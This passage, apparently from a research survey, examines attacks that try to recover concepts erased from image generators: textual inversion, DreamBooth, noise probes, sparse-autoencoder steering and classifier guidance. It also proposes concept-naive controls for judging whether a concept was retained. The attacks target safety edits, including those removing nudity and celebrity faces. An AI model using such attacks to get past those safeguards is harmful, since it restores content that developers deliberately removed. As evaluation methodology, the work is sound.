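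Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) make a stronger claim for this kind of test in *PROBE*. They learn an artificial word for erased video generators and argue that, with all weights frozen, "any successful recovery must originate from information already encoded in the frozen parameters". But an attacker who inverts a seed also leaves the weights frozen, and Xiang and colleagues got Van Gogh images that way from a network with random weights. Even when the weights are frozen, the attacker can still store the concept in the input.

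A learned word is a much smaller input than a seed. Its 768 numbers could hold at most 12,288 bits at ordinary 16-bit precision, about ten times the limit for the longest prompt. The word also has to work with any random seed, so it can't encode one particular picture. Even so, a model that draws dogs well can draw a specific dog from a learned word, which is what textual inversion was built to do. Whether a learned word can produce an erased concept therefore depends on how close that concept is to things the model can still draw. "Church" is close to "chapel", "cathedral" and "stone building with a tower", so a word that combines them may be enough.

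Xie and colleagues recognised that a word trained on clips of dogs can lower the prediction error by encoding grass and leashes instead of the dog. They therefore added a second objective that pulls the model's estimate of the finished video towards the reference clips. This makes the word more likely to capture the dog, but it does not show whether the dog came from the model or from the clips.

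### Textual inversion on concepts the model had not learned

Pham and colleagues saw that their argument needed a control. If textual inversion could produce things a model had never seen, then even filtering the training data would not keep a concept out. They ran two experiments to test this, described in an appendix to the 2023 version of their paper.

One test used the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four film characters. A search for similar images in LAION-5B, the collection the model's training data came from, found many of Sonic and Miles Morales, only a few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spiderman 2099, whose film came out after the collection did. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 than for the other two.

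For the other, they trained one small diffusion model on all ten digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a second on the same set without the zeros. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with the second model.

Both results support using the attack as a test of memory, but Pham and colleagues present them as example pictures without success rates. "Much worse" could mean that textual inversion almost never works on an unknown concept or that it works 30% of the time, and the 60% for ESD would be stronger evidence of memory in the first case. Spiderman 2099 had also been in comic books since the 1990s, and a model that can draw Spider-Man can already draw most of the costume.

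The art-free model provides another control. Ren and colleagues tried textual inversion on it with the same Van Gogh paintings they had used for the adapter. This failed to produce the style, but the same procedure worked on Stable Diffusion. The art-free model could therefore learn the style from the paintings through extra weights but not through a single word. This is the best available evidence that textual inversion works only when the model already has some knowledge of the concept.

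This evidence again consists of example pictures, and it covers only one artist. It is also weaker, as already described, because the model lacks all painting and not only Van Gogh. Ren and colleagues include no positive control showing that textual inversion works on the art-free model for anything, so the method may just work badly with that text encoder. Testing whether it can learn a word for a familiar photographic subject, such as a particular bicycle, would settle this.

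Pham and colleagues also offer a transfer test as evidence. They put words learned on erased models into prompts for the original model, and it produced the erased concepts too. They argue that since the same words trigger the concept in both models, the edit must have blocked only the ordinary words for it.

Transfer shows that the learned word is not specific to the erased model. However, the two models share the same text encoder and most of their weights, so a word that described a church as a combination of towers, arches and stone would work in both even if one had lost the concept. To test for this, the evaluator could learn a word for something neither model was trained on and check whether it also transfers. If it does, transfer is not evidence that the erased model kept the concept.

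The results in the other direction are weaker. Weng and colleagues found that learned words brought many object classes above 50% when the attacker could use the erased model to learn the words, but most classes stayed below 50% without that access. So part of the attack's success comes from fitting the word to the erased model. This fitting may find a hidden route to the concept or build a new one.

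### When the attack fails

A failed textual inversion attack is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost the concept or may have become worse at learning new words or at drawing in general. Lu and colleagues measured both the attack's success and the model's accuracy on unrelated concepts for seven erasure methods.

| Erased model | Concept after textual inversion (%) | Unrelated concepts, plain prompt (%) |
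|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 52.2 |

The methods that best resisted the attack also did the most damage elsewhere. The two columns rank the seven methods in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Pham and colleagues also noticed that where the attack did poorly on Forget-Me-Not, for chain saws, churches and English springers, the model drew unrelated subjects badly too.

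Damage probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The gradient-ascent model still draws unrelated concepts about 70% as often as the UCE model does. If damage reduced the success of textual inversion by the same proportion, the rate would fall from 71.2% to about 50%, but the actual rate is 0.6%. This calculation is only suggestive, because learning a new word may be more easily disrupted than drawing from an old one. The comparison between ESD-u and ESD-x is clearer. ESD-u draws unrelated concepts nearly as well as ESD-x, yet the attack succeeds less than half as often on it, so that difference is more likely to concern the erased concept.

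As with inverted seeds, the evaluator can check this directly by trying a concept the developer did not erase. Suppose STEREO has removed churches and the evaluator tries to learn a word from 30 pictures of lighthouses. If that works, the 6.3% for erased concepts reflects something specific to them. If it fails, the model can no longer learn words from pictures, so the attack can't show whether churches were erased.

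Even a specific failure may not mean that the model has lost the knowledge. STEREO's training against adversarial prompts could stop text from eliciting the concept while leaving other ways to elicit it. Its higher rate in the ten-step completion test fits that explanation, but could also come from the original model's contribution.

Lu and colleagues suggest that damage to nearby concepts may be a consequence of truly destroying a concept. That may be true when a trained model is edited, since related concepts share weights. But a model trained without art still generates good photographs, so lacking a concept doesn't itself cause the damage. Comparing an edited model with one never trained on the concept would show how much of the damage is avoidable.

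### Fine-tuning on pictures of the concept

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, went further by using attacks that change the model's weights. They tested models edited with ESD and UCE on ten objects and five painters. The first attack used DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a specific subject from a few pictures. It fine-tuned the erased model for 500 steps on examples of the concept and linked them to a rare word. The second, which they call ESD-Attack, reversed ESD's training objective for about 200 steps and needed only the concept's name.

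| Average over ten objects | ESD (%) | UCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| After erasure | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0 | 58.3 |
| After ESD-Attack | 76.7 | 48.8 |

Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppress the concepts without eliminating them. They did not run either attack on a model that had never learned the concepts, which makes the DreamBooth results hard to interpret. The art-free model used a similar procedure to learn styles from a few paintings, so a model that had never learned the concepts might well have reached 50% too.

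After UCE was used to erase golf balls, the model still drew them 68.5% of the time. After DreamBooth training on pictures of golf balls, the rate was 15.0%. The model clearly knew what a golf ball was, so the lower figure measures how well DreamBooth attached the pictures to a new word. A high rate after DreamBooth could equally mean that the training taught the model the concept, rather than that the model remembered it.

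Styles have the opposite problem, because their scores end up too high. For Caravaggio, the CLIP score was 0.226 with the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth. Restoring what the original model knew should bring the score back to about 0.226, so anything beyond that probably came from the supplied pictures. Liu and Zhang instead interpret such scores as a recovery that surpasses the original. The 0.971 may also come from a different measurement, because in tests by Lu and colleagues, even the unedited model's images matched the concept's name at only about 0.30 on the same scale.

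ESD-Attack seems to be better evidence of surviving knowledge because it supplies no pictures, but it is convincing only if the original model played no part in it. Its training target uses noise predictions from a network that Liu and Zhang write as θ, while they write the erased model as θ′. If θ is the original model, the attack copies the concept from a network that still had it. If θ is instead the erased model, the result does not fit ESD well, because amplifying an ESD model's response to "church" should make churches rarer, not restore them to 74.5%.

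Fine-tuning on unrelated material avoids both problems. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that erased concepts can return after ordinary fine-tuning. Some even appear under prompts for something else, such as an erased automobile in response to a prompt for an airplane. Erased concepts returned in at least one test with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD, but not with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff. Since the fine-tuning data didn't include the erased concept, its return is good evidence that the weights still held it.

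### Language models that can use facts they never learned

Research on language models has a clear example of supplied evidence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the available text and some on text with hazardous biology filtered out. The filtered models kept their general abilities but scored at about chance when asked for facts on the filtered topics without a list of answers to choose from.

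The group then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them in two ways. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, although their developers had kept this knowledge out of their training.

A correct open-book answer therefore isn't evidence that a model had stored the fact. The image attacks also range from closed-book to open-book. A plain prompt is a closed-book question, a learned word is something like a page of notes, and an inverted seed or a picture with a small hole is an open-book question.

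A model can also be unable to use supplied evidence and still remember the facts. Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text, made the filtered models bad at using the abstracts. But when it was used alone on an unfiltered model, it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. An erased image generator that fails to redraw a church may likewise still remember what churches look like.

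The filtered models also show how useful a naive baseline is for fine-tuning attacks. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not restore their missing biology knowledge, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer usually undo other safeguards. The speed of relearning can therefore help distinguish a model that had a concept erased from one that was never trained on it. Liu and Zhang's 500 steps would be much more informative if compared with the number of steps a concept-naive generator needs to reach the same rate.

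### Substitutes for retraining

An evaluator who can't retrain a full generator has cheaper options, but each one introduces a different confound.

| Substitute | What it keeps equal | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained with and without the concept | architecture, training and most of the data | may not behave like large generators |
| Public models trained on filtered data | general drawing ability, roughly | leaked examples and unequal quality |
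| Pictures of things newer than the training data | the model itself | older relatives of the new thing |

Small paired models, such as the MNIST pair, give the cleanest comparison because the only intended difference between them is the concept. They also take very little compute to train. But a generator trained on only nine digits has few related concepts to build on, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on thousands of things that resemble a church. Small models may therefore understate what a large model can do with a concept it was never trained on. A pair trained on a few hundred classes of photographs, with one class left out for one of the models, would be more realistic.

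Evaluators can use filtered public models without training their own, but the filters rarely match the concept under test. Ren and colleagues report that the Creative Commons images used to train the generator CommonCanvas still include plenty of art. Their own model is a good control for paintings but not for sculpture, which makes up more than half of the art that got through their filter. Pham and colleagues also point out that filters for sexual content miss many images. An attack may succeed on a filtered model because of images the filter missed, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate how much the erased model retains.

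A control model that generally produces worse images than the erased model has the opposite effect. Attacks on it will fail more often, so the erased model will seem to retain more of the concept than it does. The evaluator can check for this by running the attack on both models with a concept that both have learned. The evaluator should also check the text encoder, because a generator trained on no Van Goghs can still get visual information about his work from CLIP.

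Testing a concept the model was never trained on avoids the problem of matching two models, because the evaluator uses the same generator throughout. Faces suit this test best. The evaluator can replace the 25 photographs of Brad Pitt with 25 of a private person, taken with consent, and run textual inversion on the unedited model to measure how well it learns a face that was almost certainly not in its training data. The celebrity detector can't recognise private people, so a face-matching system would have to replace it. If about 60% of the generated images matched the person, the results for ESD and UCE on film stars would no longer be evidence that the erased models had retained those faces.

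The approach works less well for broad classes. A church built last year still belongs to a class the model was trained on, and no recent invention resembles fish as closely as a tench resembles other fish. The new thing should also be as hard to draw as the erased one, which is difficult to establish in advance.

Proper retraining may be practical if one model serves as the control for all 13 concepts that Lu and colleagues tested. Training a model without any of them would take about 11,400 processor-hours, assuming it needs as much compute as the art-free model. Training a separate model for each concept would take about 149,000, nearly as much as Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself. The shared model would lack a little more than each test requires, but ten kinds of object and three painters are a small loss for a model trained on nine million pictures.

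## Does the output show anything the input did not specify?

When an erased model returns the attacker's picture almost unchanged, it may have added nothing. Rusanovsky and colleagues reproduced their church pictures with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 28.7 decibels, which means a typical pixel error of less than 4% of the brightness range. A match that close shows that the inversion was accurate, but it leaves little in the output that could have come from what the model learned about churches.

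The weight of a result depends on how much more often it would occur in a model that has the concept than in one that lacks it:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{output}\mid\text{model has the concept})}{P(\text{output}\mid\text{model lacks the concept})}$$

Suppose a model that retains the concept of a church returns a near-perfect copy of the input 96% of the time, and a model that doesn't returns one 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.07, so a copy hardly changes the odds that the model retains the concept. Now suppose the output contains a correct detail missing from the input 20% of the time if the model retains the concept and 2% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio is 10, so such a detail is much stronger evidence, even though the attack succeeds far less often by this measure.

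In *TINA+*, Xiang and colleagues accept that an output's resemblance to the target does not by itself prove that the model retains the erased concept. They respond by restricting the path from the seed to the picture, but they still count a reproduction of the target as a success. An evaluator can also check the output for correct details that the input did not supply.

### Measuring how close two pictures are

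To find details the input did not specify, the evaluator needs to know how far the output departs from the input. The usual measures differ in what counts as a departure.

PSNR is the simplest measure of similarity between two pictures. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared difference between them. The other measures pass both pictures through trained networks and compare the responses. LPIPS compares them position by position. DINO, a network trained on pictures without labels, gives one summary vector for each whole picture. DreamSim combines such summaries from several networks and adjusts them to fit people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Copy detectors are trained to match a picture with edited versions of itself.

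| Measure | Copies it can miss | New pictures it can mistake for copies |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | shifted, mirrored or recoloured | two plain scenes with similar skies |
| LPIPS | mirrored or heavily cropped | two pictures with the same layout and texture |
| DINO similarity | a small copied part of a larger scene | two similar churches from the same angle |
| DreamSim | a copied detail that viewers rarely notice | a new subject in the same pose and colours |
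| Copy detection | the same design from another viewpoint | two photographs of the same landmark |

PSNR is useful for checking inversion but poor for detecting novelty, because mirroring an image of a church lowers the score sharply without adding any information about churches. A copy detector combined with DreamSim would cover more cases. Neither measures whether a new detail is correct, which for a person's face may depend on something as small as a scar.

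If the attacker supplied 30 pictures, the evaluator should compare each output with all 30 and keep the closest match, since the model may have copied any of them. A match with something the attacker withheld suggests instead that the model remembered it. For example, if a mask covers an unusual tower and the model fills the hole with the same tower, it can't have copied the tower from the visible input.

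### Requiring the concept without the copy

A joint test counts an output as a success only if a detector finds the concept in it and the output is not a near-copy of anything the attacker supplied.

The evaluator should set the limit for a near-copy using pictures whose relationship is known. They can mirror, crop, blur and recolour the source picture, and choose a limit that counts all of these versions as copies. Pairs of unrelated church photographs should not count as copies under that limit. If the two groups overlap, the measure is unsuitable for that concept.

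A difference between output and input is not enough, because a failed reconstruction also differs from its source. Many classifiers still label a blurred church at 15 decibels as a church, so it could pass a carelessly designed test that requires only that the output differ from the input and be recognized as the concept. The difference also has to concern the concept, because a new sky above the same church shows only that the model can draw skies.

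Ordinary inversion can't pass the joint test because it is designed to reproduce the source image. The evaluator has to change the attack so that the output can differ from the source, perhaps by adding fresh noise to the inverted latent or using a prompt for a different view. If the changed attack fails, that is little evidence about whether the model retains the concept, since the change may have moved the sampler away from it.

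Styles are harder to judge, because a model can also apply the brushwork in the supplied picture to a new subject. Better evidence that the model retained the style would be a habit of composition or a choice of colour that appears in the artist's other work but not in the supplied picture.

### A face from another angle

Suppose a developer has erased an actor from a generator. The attacker supplies one photograph, taken from the front when the actor was 30, against a grey wall. The evaluator asks for the same person in left profile, at 60, on a beach, without giving the name. A face-recognition system matches the output to the actor, and the picture is plainly not a copy of the photograph.

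The beach is almost no evidence, because the generator can put any face on a beach. The profile is better evidence, since the photograph doesn't show the left ear or the full outline of the nose. But the generator was trained on many faces and can estimate a plausible profile from a front view. It can also add grey hair and wrinkles to anyone. Face-recognition systems are designed to tolerate changes in angle and age, so a generic guess may well match.

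A private person can again serve as the control. The evaluator gives the same erased model a similar photograph of that person and makes the same request. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs match the actor and 55 of 100 match the private person. The standard error of that difference is about seven percentage points, so the result gives no reason to think the model remembers the actor. Several private people would make a better control than one, because some faces are easier to reconstruct than others.

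Details that can't be predicted from general knowledge are more useful. Suppose the actor has a mole below the left ear, visible in many published photographs but hidden in the one supplied. If the model draws a mole there in 2% of pictures of private people but in 8 of 100 pictures of the actor, chance would produce a result that high only about once in a thousand tests. The evaluator needs to choose the mole before looking at the outputs, since a search through enough faces will turn up some coincidence.

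Changing the actor's age can help in the same way if the training data included the actor at other ages. The evaluator could ask for the actor at 20 and compare the result with real photographs from that time. Crooked teeth that the actor later had straightened would be hard to explain without memory if they matched the photographs, whereas smoother skin would be expected in any younger face.

### Adding noise instead of a picture

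An attack that supplies no picture can't produce a copy of one. The noise-based probe by Lu and colleagues is the clearest example. It keeps the original prompt and changes only the sampler:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{\left|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\eta\sigma_t^2\right|}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here ẑ₀ is the network's current estimate of the clean latent, ε is newly sampled noise, and σ_t is the usual amount of that noise at step t. With η = 1, this is a standard sampler that adds some randomness. A larger η makes the latent noisier than the schedule specifies, and sampling can then enter regions that the erased model would not normally reach.

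The group tried six values of η from 1 to 1.85, each with four slightly different noise scales. For each prompt, they used CLIP to select the best of the 24 images, then ran the classifier on that one.

| Erased model | Plain prompt, no added noise (%) | Standard noise, no search (%) | Best of 24 with extra noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 13.8 | 27.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
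| STEREO | 0.0 | – | 1.1 |

The middle column is the most valuable because it involves neither a picture nor a search. For ESD-x and UCE, ordinary sampling noise produced most of the effect. This noise is also a practical problem for these methods, since many users already run samplers that add it.

Lu and colleagues also give a proof sketch that noise makes the probability of the erased concept greater than zero. The sketch assumes that the model retains some of the concept, so it can't serve as evidence that it does. A positive probability would also prove very little, because random noise has some chance, however tiny, of producing almost any latent, even with a random network. The evidence for retention is how often the model produces the concept.

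STEREO's rate is low, at 1.1%, even with the search. Its edit may have reached further into the model, but it also made the model worse at drawing unrelated subjects, which would lower the rate too.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

The search adds almost no information about what a church looks like, but it can raise the success rate a great deal. If each image has probability p of passing by accident, the probability that at least one of k independent images passes is

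$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 1% and k at 24, this comes to 21%. An evaluator who keeps the best of 24 images from the erased model but takes only one from the control could find a gap of 20 points between two identical models. The control needs the same number of tries, range of settings and rule for choosing the best image.

Shi and colleagues repeated the noise probe on 67 combinations of a concept and an erased model. One try per prompt produced the concept in 4% of cases, and the best of 24 tries produced it in 39%. The single-try rate is lower than Lu and colleagues found with standard noise, probably in part because Shi's team had already discarded every prompt and seed for which the erased model still drew the concept.

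Choosing the highest-scoring image also makes a detector's mistakes more likely to be selected. Some of the winning images in this rerun were entirely black, but a CLIP-based detector had scored them as showing the concept. One misscored image barely changes the average of a large sample, but it can become the result when only the highest score counts.

The same problem arises whenever an evaluator tries several prompts, attack strengths or layers and reports only the best result. It is safer to choose the settings on one set of images and measure success on another.

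### A direction taken from the original model

Shi and colleagues designed SAE-Audit, the method behind their activation results described earlier, to separate choosing from testing in this way. The attacker supplies a direction taken from the original model rather than a picture or a word. SAE-Audit uses the same direction for every test prompt, whereas earlier restoration tests on classifiers used a new set of original-model values for each picture.

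To find the direction for "cat", the group wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the animal, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with "dog" instead of "cat". Each concept had five kinds of scene, with four pairs of prompts and ten seeds per scene. The group used three scenes to find the direction, one to choose its strength and one to test it. They kept only cases where the original model drew the cat and the erased model did not.

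They then chose three of the network's 38 usable blocks and trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activity in each. For every feature it found, they calculated

$$V = A\,(1-R)$$

where A measures how strongly and consistently the feature distinguishes cats from dogs in the original model, and R is the share of that difference left in the erased model, between 0 and 1. A high V identifies a feature that used to respond to cats and no longer does. The ten highest-scoring features in each block make up the direction d, with the original model's average cat-minus-dog differences as their values. During generation, the audit changes the erased model's activity h to

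$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

at every position in the picture and at all 50 steps. The weights, prompt and seed stay the same. A matched control spreads the same values over randomly chosen features.

The group ran the audit on 13 concepts and six erasure methods, two of which (SPEED and SDErasure) have not been discussed so far. Of the 78 combinations, 11 had too few usable cases, mainly because the erased model still drew the concept. For the other 67, the group tried two rules for choosing blocks. One favours blocks that respond consistently to the concept, and the other favours blocks whose response is large compared with background activity. A combination counted as recovered if the direction beat the random control by at least 20 percentage points and passed a paired statistical test.

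| Domain | Combinations tested | Recovered under either rule | Concept detected, large-response rule (%) | Random directions, same rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 | 68 | 4 |
| Styles | 19 | 5 | 24 | 1 |
| Characters and logos | 20 | 9 | 17 | 1 |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 | 66 | 5 |

For cats erased with ESD-x, the better rule had a recovery rate of 74%, compared with 0% for the random control. With ESD-u, the rate was only 10%. All five style recoveries were of Seurat. Monet stayed at 0% under all six erasure methods, although the detector recognised only 47% of the original model's Monets, which limited how high the rate could go.

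The Monet result doesn't show that erasure removed his style. When the group added the full average difference between Monet and ordinary paintings, without selecting features, the detector found Monet in 88% of images from the ESD-u model, nearly twice the original model's rate. Adding this direction should not push the rate above the original's if it only restores what the edit weakened, so the excess probably came from the direction itself. The images had Monet's brushwork but not his compositions.

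### Keeping the rest of the scene

A detector can respond to a few pieces of the concept, so Shi and colleagues also checked whether the scene was preserved. They used CLIP to measure how closely the altered image resembles the erased model's image, and divided this by how closely the original model's image resembles the erased model's image. They counted a ratio of at least 0.9 as keeping the scene. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 also met this criterion often enough to beat the random control by 20 points.

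The bicycle results show why the check is useful. Under the large-response rule, the detector found a bicycle in every test image for five erasure methods. The prompts also included a person. A person appeared in almost all the images from the original and erased models but in only 1% of the altered images, where repeated bicycle frames filled the picture.

Unlike a test for copying, the criterion favors images that resemble the erased model's output, which doesn't contain the concept. A high ratio therefore suggests that the attack added something to the scene instead of replacing it, but it doesn't show whether the addition is correct. All five Seurat results passed, even though the direction had mostly restored pointillist dots. When the group gave the detector an extra label, "a pointillist painting", the Seurat rate for ESD-x fell from 94% to 19%, while the original model's fell only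 from 88% to 75%.

### Follow-up tests on new images

The main results are exploratory because Shi and colleagues saw some test results before settling parts of the method, and because the figures for individual concepts use whichever block rule did better. They therefore rebuilt the audit for the cat concept erased with UCE, fixed every setting, and generated images for six new scenes.

The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random control and none for the erased model alone. This gain of 14.6 points is below the paper's own threshold for recovery. The same combination reached 76% in the main results. Part of the drop comes from keeping every prompt this time, including those for which the original model also failed. The original model produced a cat in only 21 of 48 images. Even so, the direction restored at most a third of the original model's rate.

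People judged a sample of 80 images more favourably. At least two of three raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 altered images, compared with 2 of 20 for the random control. In 10 of the 20 altered images, at least two raters also agreed that the image contained everything else in the prompt, in the right relation. The same was true of 1 image from the random control and 16 from the original model. So for this one concept and method, some of the restored cats were recognisable cats in the requested scenes.

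The group also compared five ways of choosing the features, with the same 48 prompts and seeds and the same strength. With features chosen by the group's own score, the erased model drew 8 cats. With features that still responded to cats after the edit, it drew none. With features chosen by the rule from SAeUron, a method that uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts, it drew 21, as many as the original model. Because the erased model was the same each time, the rate can't directly measure how much of the concept it retains.

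The group also gave both models identical latents and prompts, to check that the features had not weakened merely because the two models were drawing different pictures. The weakening remained, but only 8 of the 30 chosen features stayed on the list. The group has not tested directions built from the new list.

A trial on FLUX.1-schnell gave a much weaker result. After the group erased the English springer, a dog breed, with a method called Double Projections, the detector found the breed in 11 of 48 altered images, compared with 8 with random directions and 6 with no intervention. Random directions alone produced more than half of the gain in average detector score.

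### Did the cat come from the direction?

Random directions control for the size of the push and show that disturbing the network does not usually produce a cat. But they contain no information about cats, so they can't show how a model that never learned about cats would respond to the real direction. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and list "synthesis of target content from supplied information" among the possible explanations.

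The direction contains at most 1,280 numbers for each of three blocks, or 3,840 in all, about five times as many as a learned word. It is the same at every position, so it can't specify where a cat's ears go. When a recognisable cat sits in the right place in a new scene, the arrangement must have come from the model. However, applying the same direction everywhere can supply a texture such as fur. The failures included pictures filled with cat fur but no cat, and a grey figure with its hand in Spider-Man's web-shooting pose.

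The direction can also produce the concept when the prompt doesn't name it. In an earlier version of the audit, the group added the cat direction while prompting the ESD-x model for dogs. A detector found a cat in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 for the erased model alone and 3 with a random direction. With truck prompts, it found cats in 5 of 40. Dogs and cats share most of their visual features, and the direction describes the difference between them. A model that had learned dogs and foxes but not cats might also produce something catlike given this direction.

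Results from experiments on classifiers make this possibility harder to dismiss. *Suppression or Deletion* amplified the original model's features for birds and inserted them into a model retrained without birds, whose accuracy on birds then rose from 0% to 99.6%. The retrained model was not naive, because it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large and varied collection of photographs, and the paper credits that pretraining for the result. But retraining presumably gave the model no examples labeled "bird", so some of the effect may come from the strength of the inserted features. Inserting them doesn't work on every network, since accuracy stayed at 0% for a method that reset some of the layers.

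A concept-naive control for SAE-Audit is hard to build because separately trained networks arrange their features differently, so a cat direction from Stable Diffusion would mean nothing in another generator. Instead, the evaluator can fine-tune a copy of Stable Diffusion on a new object, such as an unreleased toy, compute the toy's direction from the copy, and add it to the original model, which was not trained on the toy. The two models would still share most of their weights, as a model and its erased version do. This test shows how much a direction can supply by itself. If the original model generates the toy about as often as erased models generate cats, SAE-Audit's successes don't require any memory of the erased concept.

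Stopping the push early would also help. In a mostly older set of audits, adding the direction during only the first 25 steps succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 24% for all 50 steps. The model finished those cats without further help, but the latent may already have contained a rough cat by then. A push of only two or three steps would leave more of the image for the model to generate.

### Steering with a classifier

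Classifier-guided probing supplies a direction that changes at every step. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on noisy latents to estimate whether each one contains the erased concept. During generation, they calculate how the latent would have to change for the classifier to become more confident, and move it that way. In simplified form,

$$z_t' = z_t - s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t} L(z_t,t)$$

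where L is the classifier's error when the correct answer is "church", s is the strength of the guidance and σ_t is the noise level. Lu and colleagues report that this reveals traces of erased concepts even in models that had resisted their other probes.

The classifier can recognise a church, so it brings in knowledge from outside the erased model, and in a more adaptable form than SAE-Audit does. Each correction has 16,384 numbers and depends on the current latent, so the classifier can strengthen a vertical shape in one corner until it becomes a tower. With enough guidance, a model that draws stone and sky well might produce a church even if it had never learned to draw one. This is most worrying for the models that had resisted the other probes, because their apparent recovery depends on the probe that uses the classifier.

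A control is easier to arrange here because the classifier reads latents, not the network's internal features. The same classifier can therefore steer any generator with the same encoder and noise schedule, including one trained without churches. The evaluator would gradually raise the guidance strength s in that generator and in the erased model, and record the value at which churches begin to appear in each. If the erased model needs much less guidance than an equally capable model trained without churches, that is evidence that it retained the concept.

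The evaluator should score the results with a different classifier from the one used for guidance. Guidance can produce patterns that its own classifier labels as a church but that don't look like one to anyone else, and scoring with that classifier would count them as successes. The evaluator should also repeat the test with null text, because a prompt containing "church" may make an edited model steer away from churches while the classifier steers towards them. The guidance strength needed to overcome the prompt would then partly measure how strongly the edit opposes the guidance, rather than how much of the concept it removed from the model.

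## How can the controls be combined, and which published attacks pass them?

Each control rules out a different explanation, so an evaluator needs all of them in one experiment. An attack that fails on a random network may still work on a capable model that never learned the concept, and a low input-only baseline doesn't rule out success through an extensive search. Missing rates can rarely be filled in from other papers, because papers use different pictures, classifiers and numbers of tries.

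### One experiment on four models

Suppose a developer has erased the concept of churches from a model, and an attacker supplies pictures of churches with the towers hidden. The evaluator chooses 100 such pictures that were not used to design the attack, then runs the attack separately on the original, erased, concept-naive and random models. Each run uses the same prompts, the same number of optimisation steps and restarts, and the same rule for choosing the best output.

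If the attack computes its input from the model under attack, as inversion does, the evaluator has to compute that input separately for each model. In the benchmark by Weng and colleagues, ESD reproduced far more objects from seeds computed from ESD itself than from seeds computed from the original model. The same classifier scores all the outputs and the attacker's inputs. The results below are invented.

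| What the classifier scores | Churches detected (%) | What contributes to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Masked pictures, no model | 20 | what the input shows |
| Random network | 5 | copying that needs no training |
| Concept-naive model | 55 | the input and general drawing ability |
| Erased model | 80 | the input, general ability and anything the edit left |
| Original model | 95 | the input, general ability and full knowledge of churches |

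If the random network had scored close to 80%, the evaluator could stop there, because the attack would need no learned knowledge. It scored 5%, so the attack passes this check. The evaluator then subtracts the concept-naive model's rate, which leaves 25 points. Subtracting the input-only baseline as well would count the input's contribution twice, since the naive model received the same pictures.

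Whether 25 points is a lot depends on how far apart the attack can push a model that knows churches and one that doesn't. Excess recovery can therefore be expressed as a share of that gap:

$$\text{excess recovery} = \frac{\text{erased}-\text{naive}}{\text{original}-\text{naive}} = \frac{80-55}{95-55} = 0.625$$

A score of 0 means that the erased model did no better than one that never learned the concept, and 1 means that it did as well as the original. Success rates need not rise in proportion to knowledge, so a score of 0.625 does not mean that 62.5% of the knowledge survived. A stronger attack might reach a 95% success rate even if only a faint trace of the concept remained.

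### When the score breaks down

If the naive model does as well as the original, the denominator is zero. The attack then can't distinguish a model with knowledge of churches from one without it, so it can't show whether the erased model still has that knowledge.

A small gap between the original and naive models is almost as bad. Suppose the original model redraws 48 of 50 churches and the naive model redraws 47. The erased model then scores 1 if it redraws 48 and 0 if it redraws 47. Ordinary inversion of church photographs may have this problem, since Rusanovsky and colleagues got 96% from both the original and the erased model.

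TINA, the text-free inversion attack, is a real example, but both ends of the scale need substitutes. The random network can stand in for the naive model, and AdvUnlearn can stand in for the original. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvUnlearn as a method that trains the text encoder, so if the tested copy has an unedited denoising network, it should behave almost like the original model when the prompt is empty.

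For Van Gogh, TINA scored 70% on AdvUnlearn and 60% on the random network. On the scale set by these two results, ESD scores 1.0 and STEREO scores −1.6. The 10-point gap between the two results has a standard error of about 9, so the ESD and STEREO scores mean little.

TINA+ reduced the random network's rate to 0%, and the gap grew to 68 points. ESD scores 0.88 and STEREO 0.68. But if a concept-naive model reached 50% under TINA+, these scores would fall to 0.56 and −0.22. The evaluator should always report the separate rates, and calculate the score only if the gap between the original and naive models is clearly larger than its margin of error.

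### How many pictures are enough?

Many of the published rates come from 50 images. With a success rate of 60%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting a 10-point difference around that rate, an evaluator who uses separate pictures for each model needs about 380 per model.

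Excess recovery is less certain than any single rate because it combines three of them. With 100 pictures per model, the invented score of 0.625 has a standard error of about 0.12, which gives a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.85. With 500 pictures, the interval narrows to between 0.52 and 0.73.

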